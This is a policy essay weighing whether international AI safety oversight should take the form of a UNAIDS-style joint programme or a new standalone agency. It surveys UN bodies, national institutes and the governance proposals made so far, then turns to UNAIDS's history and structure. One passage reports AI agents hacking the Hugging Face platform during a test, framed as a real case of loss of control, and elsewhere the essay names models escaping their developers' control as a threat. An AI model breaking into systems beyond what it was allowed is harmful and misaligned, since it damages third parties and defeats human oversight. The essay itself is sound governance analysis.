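# Joint Programme or New Agency: What UNAIDS, UN-Water and UN-Energy Teach about Building an International AI Safety Body

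## The choice between a joint programme and a new agency

An international AI safety body would have some oversight of advanced AI, and might assess risks, set standards, test models or check whether states and companies keep to agreed rules. Governments that want to build one through the United Nations have two main options. They could ask several existing UN agencies to run it together as a joint programme, with a common board and budget, or they could found a new agency with its own charter, money and staff. The UN has tried a joint programme once, with UNAIDS, which 11 agencies own together and which has coordinated the UN's work on HIV since 1996. It has also tried looser arrangements, such as UN-Water and UN-Energy, where agencies that work on water or energy compare plans. Founding a new body is more common. Examples include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, the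 Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002 and the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in 2009.

The choice arises because AI affects the work of most UN agencies, but none is responsible for the safety of the most capable systems. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) writes technical standards for AI, UNESCO has a recommendation on AI ethics, the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes guidance on AI in medicine, and the UN's disarmament office deals with military uses. In 2023 the Secretary-General convened an expert group, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that many UN entities touch on AI governance but that none covers all of it, because each has a specific mandate. For the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial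 intelligence governance* (2024), a working group led by ITU and UNESCO surveyed 45 UN entities and collected more than 50 laws and other instruments that bear on AI or on related subjects such as data, patents and cybersecurity. On existential risk and AI-driven attacks against states, the group wrote only that the UN's role needed further deliberation.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026, carrying an AFP report). AFP wrote that international regulation looked unrealistic while the United States and China compete for the lead. Institutional design will not make those two governments agree, but if they and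 others do agree on something, it will determine who may examine a model, who pays the examiners and who can stop them.

Advice to the UN has so far leaned against a new agency. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence considered one but did not recommend it for now, though its members thought AI might eventually need "harder functions" such as verification and enforcement. The white paper concluded that, for a subject as broad as AI, several entities should share the functions of governance. That conclusion calls for some caution, since the entities that reached it would keep the work under that arrangement.

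### How the UN system fits together

The Secretary-General directs only part of the UN system. He chairs the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, which is made up of the heads of 31 organisations: the UN itself, 12 funds and programmes such as UNICEF, 15 specialised agencies and three related organisations, including the IAEA. The board's *FAQ* describes the UN system as decentralised, with each body having its own constitution, mandate, governing bodies and budget.

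A specialised agency, such as WHO, ITU or UNESCO, has its own founding treaty. Its member states approve its budget and choose its head, and the UN Secretary-General cannot command it. If the UN General Assembly wanted ITU to start testing AI models, it could ask, but ITU's members would decide. The UN's funds and programmes are more closely tied to its central bodies, because the General Assembly created most of them, but they too have governing boards of states, such as the 36-member board of the UN Development Programme (UNDP).

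The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a UN organ of 54 states, can create programmes that span UN agencies. It created UNAIDS in July 1994 by resolution 1994/24. Such a resolution does not amend the agencies' treaties, so each cosponsor (an agency that jointly owns and carries out the programme) still answers to its own board. UNAIDS's published governance rules connect these boards to the UNAIDS board loosely. A committee of the agency heads must ensure that the cosponsors' boards discuss the UNAIDS board's relevant decisions, but a cosponsor's board can still spend its money on something else.

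The Chief Executives Board meets twice a year and offers guidance, but it cannot move tasks or money from one agency to another. Only the Security Council can make decisions that bind all UN member states, and the United States and China each hold a veto there.

Funding differs in a similar way. Assessed contributions are membership dues that states must pay under the organisation's rules. All other contributions are voluntary, and they are either core or earmarked. The recipient may spend core funding on any part of its agreed programme, whereas the donor restricts earmarked funding to a particular purpose. With core funding, an AI safety body could decide for itself which risks to study first. If its funding were earmarked, one government might pay for work on cyberattacks while nobody paid for work on loss of control. UNAIDS has no assessed income. The *Review of the Management and Administration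 of the Joint United Nations Programme* (2019), by Eileen Cronin and Keiko Kamioka of the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), describes a programme funded by voluntary contributions, with core funds for the secretariat, seed money for the cosponsors, and additional funds that are mostly earmarked. An AI safety body would have to judge the products of a few rich countries, so depending on voluntary contributions from those countries would be an obvious weakness. Assessed contributions are steadier, although states sometimes withhold them too.

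### Four forms

States have three options between leaving matters as they are and founding a new agency. They can make one existing agency the lead on a subject. They can leave the subject with many agencies and have them meet in a coordination mechanism, a standing forum with no authority over its members. Or they can set up a cosponsored joint programme, which has its own board, secretariat and shared budget, while the agencies that own it do much of the work. A new agency is a standalone body with its own founding instrument, governing body, budget and staff.

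| | Lead agency | Coordination mechanism | Cosponsored joint programme | Standalone body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | The agency's existing treaty or statute, plus a decision to take on the subject | Terms of reference that the agencies agree among themselves, usually under the Chief Executives Board | An ECOSOC resolution, in the one case that exists | Its own treaty or statute |
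| Who governs | The agency's own member states | The member agencies, by agreement | A board; in UNAIDS, 22 governments vote, while cosponsors and five NGO delegates take part without a vote | Its own governing body, usually of states |
| Who pays | The agency's members and donors | The member agencies, with gifts for shared work | Donors, through the shared budget, and the cosponsors from their own funds | Members through dues, donors through gifts, or both |
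| Who employs the staff | The agency | The member agencies, one of which may host a small secretariat | The secretariat has its own staff, with WHO handling much of the administration; each cosponsor employs the rest | The body itself |
| Whose decisions bind whom | The governing body binds the agency's staff, and its member states as far as the treaty allows; it cannot bind other agencies | The forum binds nobody | The board binds the secretariat and sets the shared budget; it cannot overrule a cosponsor's own board | The governing body binds the staff, and the members as far as the founding instrument allows |

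The last row matters most for oversight because it shows who can refuse. Other agencies can ignore a lead agency, and any member of a coordination mechanism can ignore the forum. In a joint programme, the cosponsors' boards have final authority over their own money and staff. A standalone body avoids these problems, but a state that dislikes it can decline to join, or join and not comply. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a standalone body with a treaty, an assembly and an elected council, but it has no power of enforcement. Its members must follow its standards unless they notify it that they won't. In practice, nearly all of them write the standards into national law, because their aircraft have to land in other countries.

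Setting up a new body takes longer than adding to an existing one, because states have to negotiate the new body's charter and, if the charter is a treaty, ratify it. An existing agency chosen to lead can start as soon as its members agree, but it will tend to approach AI safety from the perspective of its own field. For ITU that would be telecommunications, and for UNESCO it would be education, science and culture.

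### Six tasks for an AI safety body

Which form is best depends on what the body has to do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sorts the possible international functions into four idealised models and leaves open whether new or existing institutions should fill them. One institution need not do everything. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that combine features of the IAEA, ICAO and other bodies, and the view that AI governance may become a patchwork of overlapping institutions. Six tasks cover most of what governments and experts have asked for.

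1. Scientific assessment: regular reports on what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm. In June 2026 a UN scientific panel warned of catastrophic harm from AI, whether people misuse it or the systems do the damage unaided, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, from the UN's regional information centre.
2. Standards: common rules for building, measuring or securing AI systems. ICAO offers a working example from another field, since its council adopts aviation safety standards by a two-thirds vote.
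3. Testing of models: running AI systems through common trials before or after release. One such trial would check whether a model that behaves safely in English also does so in African languages and Caribbean creoles, where, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), models perform far worse and can be less safe.
4. Incident reporting: a channel through which states and companies learn of each other's failures. If an AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, a possibility that came up at the November summit, regulators elsewhere would want to know within hours. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism at a Security Council meeting in September, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records.
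5. Help for poorer states: money, training and equipment, so that countries without large AI industries can test and regulate what they import. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions one proposal from the Barbados summit, for regional pools of the specialised chips that AI systems run on.
6. Inspection with consequences for breach: checking whether a state or company has kept a binding rule, and acting if it has not. The IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites and reports violations of its safeguards to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

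Guterres's call in Barbados covers roughly the first five. He asked for shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need it. He did not ask for penalties, which are also where analogies with older agencies are weakest. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's white paper points out that the rules for aircraft, ships and nuclear material rest on decades of agreement about what counts as safe. There is no such agreement on AI yet, and an AI system, which may be open-source and in use in many places at once, is harder to examine in advance than an aeroplane.

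### Where the evidence comes from

Writers on AI governance often name older institutions as models without asking how well they work. *AI Global Governance* (2024), a paper from two civil-society groups, GPD and ECNL, criticises the Advisory Body's interim report for this. For UNAIDS, at least, there is plenty of evidence to consult, though no evaluator can compare the response to HIV with and without the programme, and there is no second cosponsored programme to compare it with. Evaluators can show who decided what, where the money went and whether the agencies did as they had agreed, but it is much harder to attribute lives saved or infections prevented to an institutional form.

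The evaluations come from four kinds of author. The JIU inspects organisations across the UN system, which share its costs but do not choose its questions. For the UNAIDS review, Cronin and Kamioka issued 14 questionnaires, drew on four focus groups and 64 interviews with 104 people, and watched the board at work. Such access helps inspectors find gaps in management and accountability. They learned little about results because they did not focus on the programme's technical work. They also heard little from governments, as only two states replied when the inspectors sought interviews with past and present members of the board's steering group.

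Donor governments run their own assessments, mainly through MOPAN, a network they fund to judge multilateral organisations. MOPAN applies much the same indicators to each organisation, which allows comparison between a joint programme and a specialised agency. Because its members also fund the organisations being assessed, they ask about financial control and value for money. A health ministry in a recipient country might have asked about something else.

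In a commissioned independent evaluation, the organisation or its board hires outside experts and writes their terms of reference. The experts can spend months on a single question and visit the countries concerned, but the client chooses the question and often the timing. In February 2018, for example, the head of UNAIDS commissioned an expert panel on bullying and harassment within the organisation. The JIU suspended its own inspection that July, partly because it overlapped with this review and another.

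In a self-review, an organisation pays its own staff to assess its work. Self-reviews are often the only source for what an organisation spent and did. Because staff have an incentive to report success, their admissions of failure deserve more weight than their claims of success. The agencies' white paper on AI is a self-review.

The JIU inspectors read earlier donor reviews and independent evaluations of UNAIDS before writing their own report, and later evaluators could read the JIU report. Three of these reports may therefore agree while drawing on fewer than three independent sets of observations.

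## Who deals with AI internationally now, and what has been proposed

At the end of 2026, international bodies were doing at least part of each of the first five of the six tasks, and in places they duplicated one another's work. No international body could inspect an AI developer and penalise it for breaking a rule.

| Task | Who works on it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The UN's scientific panel; the International AI Safety Report | Neither can make a company hand over evidence |
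| Standards | ITU, UNESCO, WHO and other agencies; standards bodies outside the UN, such as ISO | No agreement on when a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release |
| Testing of models | National AI safety and security institutes, sometimes jointly | Most countries have no institute and no claim on the results |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary trackers | No common definition, and no worldwide duty to report |
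| Help for poorer states | UNDP, UNESCO, ITU, the World Bank and others | No shared fund |
| Inspection with consequences | Nobody at international level | No binding worldwide safety rules to inspect against |

### The UN agencies and their working group

ITU and UNESCO do the most. By 2024 ITU had published over 100 technical standards on AI and was developing 120 more, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's white paper. Companies drive much of that work because ITU admits them as members alongside states. A fast-track procedure can approve a standard in as little as five weeks. Companies can ignore the standards unless a national law makes them compulsory. UNESCO's main instrument, its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, is also voluntary. To help governments apply it, UNESCO supplies a method for assessing how ready a country is to govern AI, and by 2024 it had results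 from more than 50 countries.

Agencies with narrower fields also issue guidance, sometimes jointly. WHO, ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization wrote joint guidelines to help developers of medical AI with patents, data rules and regulatory approval, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*. This kind of cooperation needs no new institution. Each agency knew its own part of the subject, and none had to give anything up.

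Elsewhere the agencies' work overlaps. UNDP and UNESCO each have a readiness assessment. UNESCO, UN-Habitat and the UN's disarmament research institute each run an online observatory or portal on AI policy. ITU hosts the annual AI for Good summit, and UNESCO hosts a Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. In July 2025 ITU also held an "AI Governance Dialogue", organised with 53 UN entities and attended by people from around 170 countries, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). Less than seven weeks later the UN General Assembly created a "Global Dialogue on AI Governance". ITU did not contest the new dialogue's role, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) offers the summary of ITU's dialogue as an input to the General Assembly's. Still, a small country with one official working on AI now has several meetings to attend when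 one might have been enough. HealthAI, a non-profit that works on AI in health, has asked the UN to combine the ITU and UNESCO events into a single forum.

The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI brought together nearly 50 UN entities from October 2020 to coordinate their work on AI. It wrote the white paper and drew up principles for the UN's own use of AI. Its temporary mandate ended in October 2025, once it had delivered both, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Artificial intelligence*. The agencies therefore lost their main forum for AI policy two months after the General Assembly had created two more bodies to deal with AI.

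The Secretary-General has his own unit for AI, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which replaced the office of his technology envoy in January 2025. It can convene the agencies and draft proposals, but it has no authority to give the agencies orders.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Global Digital Compact, in which all 193 UN member states promised in 2024 to cooperate more closely on AI, led to two new UN initiatives, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The General Assembly established both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and civil-society groups discuss policy. Neither mandate covers military uses of AI.

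The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), published on 1 July, describes the Panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. Its members record where scientists agree and disagree, and leave policy choices to governments. The Panel found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). Its first full report is due in 2027.

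The Panel has also begun to publish short briefs between reports, which suits a fast-moving subject better than an annual volume. The first followed an incident between May and July 2026, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI had started. Researchers had long said that loss of control would require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said that all three had come together in a real system, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The Panel called for safeguards to adapt, which comes close to policy advice. In a second brief, on capacity-building, published the day before the Barbados summit in November, the Panel encouraged countries to test AI systems in their own languages.

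The Hugging Face incident also shows the limits of the present arrangements. The Panel could analyse what had happened, but neither it nor any other international body could have required OpenAI to report the incident, open its records or change its tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) is a second scientific assessment, published in February, five months before the Panel's. It is the latest in a series of expert reports that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, though the experts had the final say on the content. Bengio also chairs this report. Having the same scientist lead both assessments lowers the risk that they contradict each other by accident, but it also makes them less independent,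 so a government that receives the same warning from both should not treat it as two separate warnings.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. According to allAfrica, Guterres said in Barbados that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined an international discussion of AI.

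The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Its recurring themes were unequal access to AI, the shortage of computing power and skills in developing countries, human rights and the protection of children. These are reasonable priorities for the countries in the room, but they largely leave open who should test the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Before the meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the Dialogue work towards a "roadmap" with a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The next session, in New York in May 2027, will be another chance to start on that roadmap.

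### The national institutes

Testing has developed mostly outside the UN. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and other governments followed. In the *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* of May 2024, ten countries and the EU backed such institutes and promised to build networks between them. That November, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched an international network. China was not among them. The members have since run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. These have included tests in different languages and tests of AI agents. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title.

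The AI safety institutes have engineers who can test frontier models and working relations with the companies that build them, both of which the UN lacks. But each institute answers to its own government, and the companies have mostly given access by agreement. All the network's founding members except Kenya were rich, and countries outside the network must rely on what the members choose to publish.

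Incident reporting is even less developed. The 2024 white paper found voluntary efforts to monitor AI incidents, but no internationally coordinated way for people to seek redress once a harm had come to light. At the 2026 G7 summit in France, leaders discussed sharing information on incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Xinhua reports that Guterres has asked for more openness about near misses as well as accidents. Aviation regulators have long relied on near-miss reports, because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

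### How the debate about centralisation began

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the choice in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), before most of these bodies existed. They drew six considerations from the history of environmental, trade and security institutions.

A single central body carries more political weight than several small ones, and it is cheaper to take part in, which matters most to poor states and civil-society groups. But central bodies take years to set up and are hard to change afterwards, so they may be a bad match for a technology that changes every few months. They also face a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules, since strict rules put states off joining and rules that everyone accepts tend to be weak.

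The last two considerations could count for or against a central body. Where there are many forums, states can choose the one that suits them. A powerful state may do this to escape an inconvenient rule, but others may do it to get around a forum that a rival has blocked. Policies are easier to coordinate within one institution, though separate institutions sometimes coordinate too. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that a badly designed one, once locked in, could be worse than fragmentation.

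A cosponsored joint programme is meant to combine the advantages of both arrangements. The UNAIDS record can help show whether it does, or whether it combines their drawbacks instead.

Three years later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, moved the discussion from how many institutions there should be to what they would do. It described four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish expert consensus on risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would spread access to advanced AI, as Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project, with the physics laboratory CERN as its precedent, would give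 leading researchers the computing power and access to models that safety research needs. The paper also described difficulties with all four. The AI Safety Project, for example, might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need them.

The UN's Scientific Panel is close to the first model. The other three have no full counterpart yet.

Later writers have mostly argued about what is feasible and what should come first. Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi (2024), in *Global AI governance*, judged that rivalry between states and the poor condition of many international institutions made an ambitious new body unlikely. They preferred to strengthen the loose set of existing institutions. GPD and ECNL compared 17 existing mechanisms and advised the UN to begin with research, risk monitoring and coordination, and to build more consensus before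 attempting more. They also wanted the UN to assess the effect on human rights before founding any new body.

### The case for building on existing agencies

The UN system's white paper gives the fullest statement of this position and calls for a "networked approach". It argues that AI is too broad for any single institutional model to cover. Judging an AI system often requires knowledge of the field in which it is used. WHO understands medical devices and ICAO understands aircraft, and both already have procedures for examining products or the authorities that regulate them. A new agency would have to hire people with this knowledge or ask the existing agencies for help.

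They also argue that states might agree sooner on particular uses of AI than on AI in general, and could collect "small but material wins" on the way. In their account, the treaties on ozone-depleting chemicals and on tobacco succeeded partly by dealing with specific things, such as the coolant in a refrigerator or the sale of cigarettes to children. New international law also takes years, while agencies can adapt the instruments they already have.

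Poor countries want the benefits of AI as much as protection from it, and the drafters think existing agencies are well placed to offer both. The drafters compare this to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which protect peaceful uses of the science and so give more countries a reason to join.

Their main example of this approach is cybersecurity. ITU helps countries set up emergency response teams, the UN's drugs and crime office deals with cybercrime, its human rights office with rights, and its disarmament office with attacks between states. A similar arrangement on counter-terrorism links 46 entities, some of them outside the UN. These examples show that agencies can share responsibility for a subject without a new institution, but they are thin evidence that the sharing works, because the drafters describe who does what and give no results.

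The approach works least well for general-purpose models. The white paper does find a case for minimum safety standards and certification, with several agencies cooperating where a system crosses sectors. But a frontier model crosses every sector, and no agency is the obvious one to lead if the danger is that the model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Sharing responsibility across a network can leave no single agency with a duty to act. The white paper also recommends that the UN invest in its own AI expertise, which suggests that the agencies behind it were not ready to examine such models in 2024.

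### The case for a new agency

Supporters of a new agency usually begin with those same models. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international watchdog similar to the IAEA, IPS reported. It would be able to inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their use, but would leave less capable AI alone. The next month Guterres said he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create one.

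The argument is that a few very capable systems pose a different kind of danger from the many ordinary uses of AI. Examining them takes scarce engineers and secure premises, so it makes sense to bring these together in one place. The examiners should be independent of the companies and of any one government. They also need a clear mandate, which a telecommunications or education agency would struggle to claim.

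Proposals differ on how much power the agency should have and how soon. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries, instead of companies, if their governments' oversight of AI met an international standard. Other states would then refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could restrict exports of specialised chips to them. Countries follow ICAO's standards partly because of a similar threat, since the United States can keep non-compliant flights out of its airspace. This approach is attractive for AI because the organisation itself would need no power to punish, but it would need the large markets to take part.

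Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes a body that would first bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a few basic measures, including model registration and "tripwires" (warning signs agreed in advance). Later, it would set standards and verify that states enforced them. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* takes a similarly gradual approach to treaties. Governments would quickly agree on a convention with shared aims and procedures, and would negotiate separate protocols on urgent problems, including one on public safety and security.

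In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised cooperation and access for developing countries, which makes it closer to Ho's Collaborative than to an inspectorate. But that September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centralise control over AI.

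Calls for AI oversight grew much louder in 2026. At that year's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards and said the world may also need an institution to do for AI some of what ITU and the IAEA do in their fields. He presented both as options to explore, and he thought it too late to call for a halt to AI development. Garekar also reports that in the same week more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding government oversight of frontier models. Like Balakrishnan, Mary Robinson, a former president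 of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once headed the chemical weapons inspectorate, took earlier institutions as precedents. They wrote in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed shared dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious disease.

Few of the 2026 calls address who would employ or pay the inspectors. More address leverage over companies. President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted sales to be conditional on the buyer's right to cut off a model in an emergency. Small states could try setting such a condition without waiting for a new agency, though a company might decline to sell to them.

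The usual objection to an IAEA for AI is that AI is too easy to copy. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers such a body unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control, as quoted in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). The objection is strong for systems already in use, since nobody can recall a model once its files are public. It is weaker for the training of frontier models, which takes enormous computing power, nearly all of it in two countries. An inspectorate limited to training would have far fewer sites to watch, though it could do little unless those two countries' governments let its inspectors in. Much of the disagreement arises because opponents are thinking of the thousands of systems in use, while supporters are thinking of a few large data centres.

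### What the Secretary-General's advisers decided

In its interim report of December 2023, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence described a "global governance deficit" and left open whether "an institution or a network of institutions" should fill it. The body mentioned Gavi and CERN as possible examples for sharing the benefits of AI.

In its final report of September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended a network of arrangements: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate them. The body found that most of what was lacking in 2024 was shared evidence, regular contact and help for poorer countries, and it thought these lighter arrangements were enough to provide them. It made harder functions,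 such as verification and enforcement, conditional on the risks of AI becoming more serious and more concentrated. It described the report as a majority consensus, so some members may have wanted more and others less.

States have carried out part of the plan by creating the Panel and the Dialogue, although the Dialogue meets once a year, not twice as the advisers had asked. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does some of the work proposed for the AI office. The fund is still a proposal, which Guterres repeated in Barbados.

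The advisers' condition now looks closer to being met, which weakens their reason for postponing an agency, though it does not settle whether one would work. The Panel's findings on the Hugging Face incident suggest that the risks are more serious than they appeared in 2024, and its figures on computing power show how concentrated the technology is. In 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without adding much detail. Guterres wants the framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it.

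### Has anyone proposed a UNAIDS for AI?

Nobody appears to have proposed a UNAIDS-type programme for AI by name, although a think-tank paper or one of the many submissions to UN consultations may well have suggested one. The well-known proposals borrow from the IAEA, ICAO, CERN, the IPCC and Gavi. UNAIDS is not among the 17 models that GPD and ECNL compared. The white paper mentions it as an example of participation, because people living with HIV sit on its board. The white paper says this involves them directly in decisions, but the board's NGO delegates have no vote.

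The omission is a little surprising, because the white paper sought a way for many agencies to share one subject without a new institution in charge, and UNAIDS is the UN's most ambitious attempt at that. HealthAI's submission comes nearest to the idea, proposing that the Global Dialogue set priorities for AI governance and coordinate the work of the whole UN system, much as the UNAIDS board does for HIV. But the Dialogue has no shared budget to distribute, and the agencies do not own it, so they would have little reason to follow its priorities over those of their own boards.

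## UNAIDS: why it was created and how it is built

The founders of UNAIDS tried to get UN agencies to follow common priorities on HIV by making the agencies co-owners of the programme. WHO alone had led the UN's work on HIV for most of the previous decade, and the other agencies had grown less willing to follow it.

### From lead agency to joint programme

Jonathan Mann, an American doctor, built the UN's first AIDS programme and raised its $109 million budget from donors himself. According to the Center for Global Development (2008), the programme was institutionally separate from WHO until 1987, when it moved into WHO and became the Global Programme on AIDS. The move brought more money and technical staff. It also put Mann under WHO's management, and he resigned in 1990 after tension with the organisation.

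Other agencies meanwhile built up their own HIV work, with reasonable grounds. UNDP's *HIV and Development* (1994), a report to its governing board, described an epidemic with grave consequences for human development, security, human rights and government. If that was right, a health agency could not run the whole response. WHO also had no authority over the other agencies, so it had to bargain with them one at a time. Its 1992 agreement with UNDP, for example, gave UNDP joint responsibility for helping countries plan their response.

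UNAIDS describes the result as a fragmented effort that frustrated governments, civil society and above all people living with HIV. UNAIDS has an interest in describing the years before it existed this way, but donor governments seem to have agreed, since several agencies were asking them for money for the same disease. They funded the Global Programme on AIDS through voluntary contributions and sat on its management committee, so WHO could not easily ignore them. It is harder to establish how much each quarrel mattered. Lindsay Knight's official history of UNAIDS's first ten years relies largely, as UNAIDS (2008) acknowledges, on interviews with more than 150 people, many of whom had taken part in the events.

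WHO's own member states took the first formal step in May 1993, when the World Health Assembly, their annual meeting, asked WHO's Director-General to study with the other agencies whether a joint programme was feasible. ECOSOC's *Resolution 1993/51* (1993) supported the request. A working group of six agencies (WHO, UNDP, UNICEF, UNESCO, the UN Population Fund and the World Bank) then drew up the "consensus option", which would move leadership, strategy, policy and technical guidance on HIV into a new inter-agency secretariat.

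The consensus had gaps. In April 1994 UNDP reported that the agencies were still discussing whether the secretariat should do the work itself or get the rest of the UN system to do it, and how many of the staff should work in the secretariat. The same report asked UNDP's board to approve both joining the programme and recruiting UNDP's own HIV officers in developing countries. UNDP promised that these officers would not duplicate anyone's work. The working group replied that it could not yet say how they would fit into the new programme, and that UNDP should decide for itself about posts that supported its own country representatives. Even before the programme existed, the agencies had accepted that each would keep its own HIV staff.

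### The founding decisions

ECOSOC endorsed the programme on 26 July 1994. The outline attached to its resolution (ECOSOC 1994) set six objectives, including global leadership, consensus on policy, stronger national programmes and more money for HIV. The six agencies would have "co-ownership" of the programme and contribute equally to its strategic direction. They also had to maintain or expand their existing HIV activities during the transition.

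A year later the chair of the cosponsors' committee told governments that HIV needed its own arrangement because of the epidemic's speed and size, its social and economic roots, the denial surrounding it and the discrimination infected people faced (ECOSOC, 1995). Some of this would apply to advanced AI, which also moves quickly and affects many fields. But the founders wanted above all to mobilise help for governments and communities, not to inspect anyone.

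The 1994 resolution did not settle the board's membership. ECOSOC decided the number and distribution of government seats in May 1995, and in July it decided how the agencies and NGOs would take part. The heads of the six agencies signed a memorandum of understanding that set out their duties, and UNAIDS opened on 1 January 1996. This was just over two and a half years after the World Health Assembly's request, even though no state had to ratify a treaty and all six agencies already worked on HIV. A joint programme for AI might therefore take longer to set up than its supporters expect.

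UNAIDS has a weaker legal basis than the agencies that cosponsor it. Cronin and Kamioka point out that under the UN Charter, ECOSOC can create programmes but not organisations. UNAIDS has no treaty and no member states of its own, and the governments on its board must be members of the cosponsoring agencies. Its memorandum of understanding is an agreement among the heads of those agencies, who can amend it only by mutual agreement.

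### The board, the cosponsors' committee and the Executive Director

The Programme Coordinating Board (PCB) governs UNAIDS. Seven of its 22 government seats belong to the group of Western European and other states, which includes most of the large donors. Africa and Asia have five each, Latin America and the Caribbean three, and Eastern Europe two. Governments serve for three years, and about a third leave each year. The cosponsors and five NGO delegates also sit on the board and may speak but not vote.

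Under the voting rules in UNAIDS's *The Governance Handbook* (2009), fifteen governments make a quorum. The board tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a simple majority of those voting is enough, and a tie counts as a defeat. The board can hold secret ballots, except on the budget. According to Cronin and Kamioka, the board had voted only once by 2019, and that vote was to publish the 2018 expert panel's report on harassment.

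The board sets the programme's policies and priorities, approves its budget and workplan, and reviews its accounts and results. It normally meets twice a year. A small bureau prepares the agenda. Its members are the board's three officers, the chair of the cosponsors' committee and the NGO delegation, so the cosponsors and NGOs have some say over what the governments discuss, although they cannot vote.

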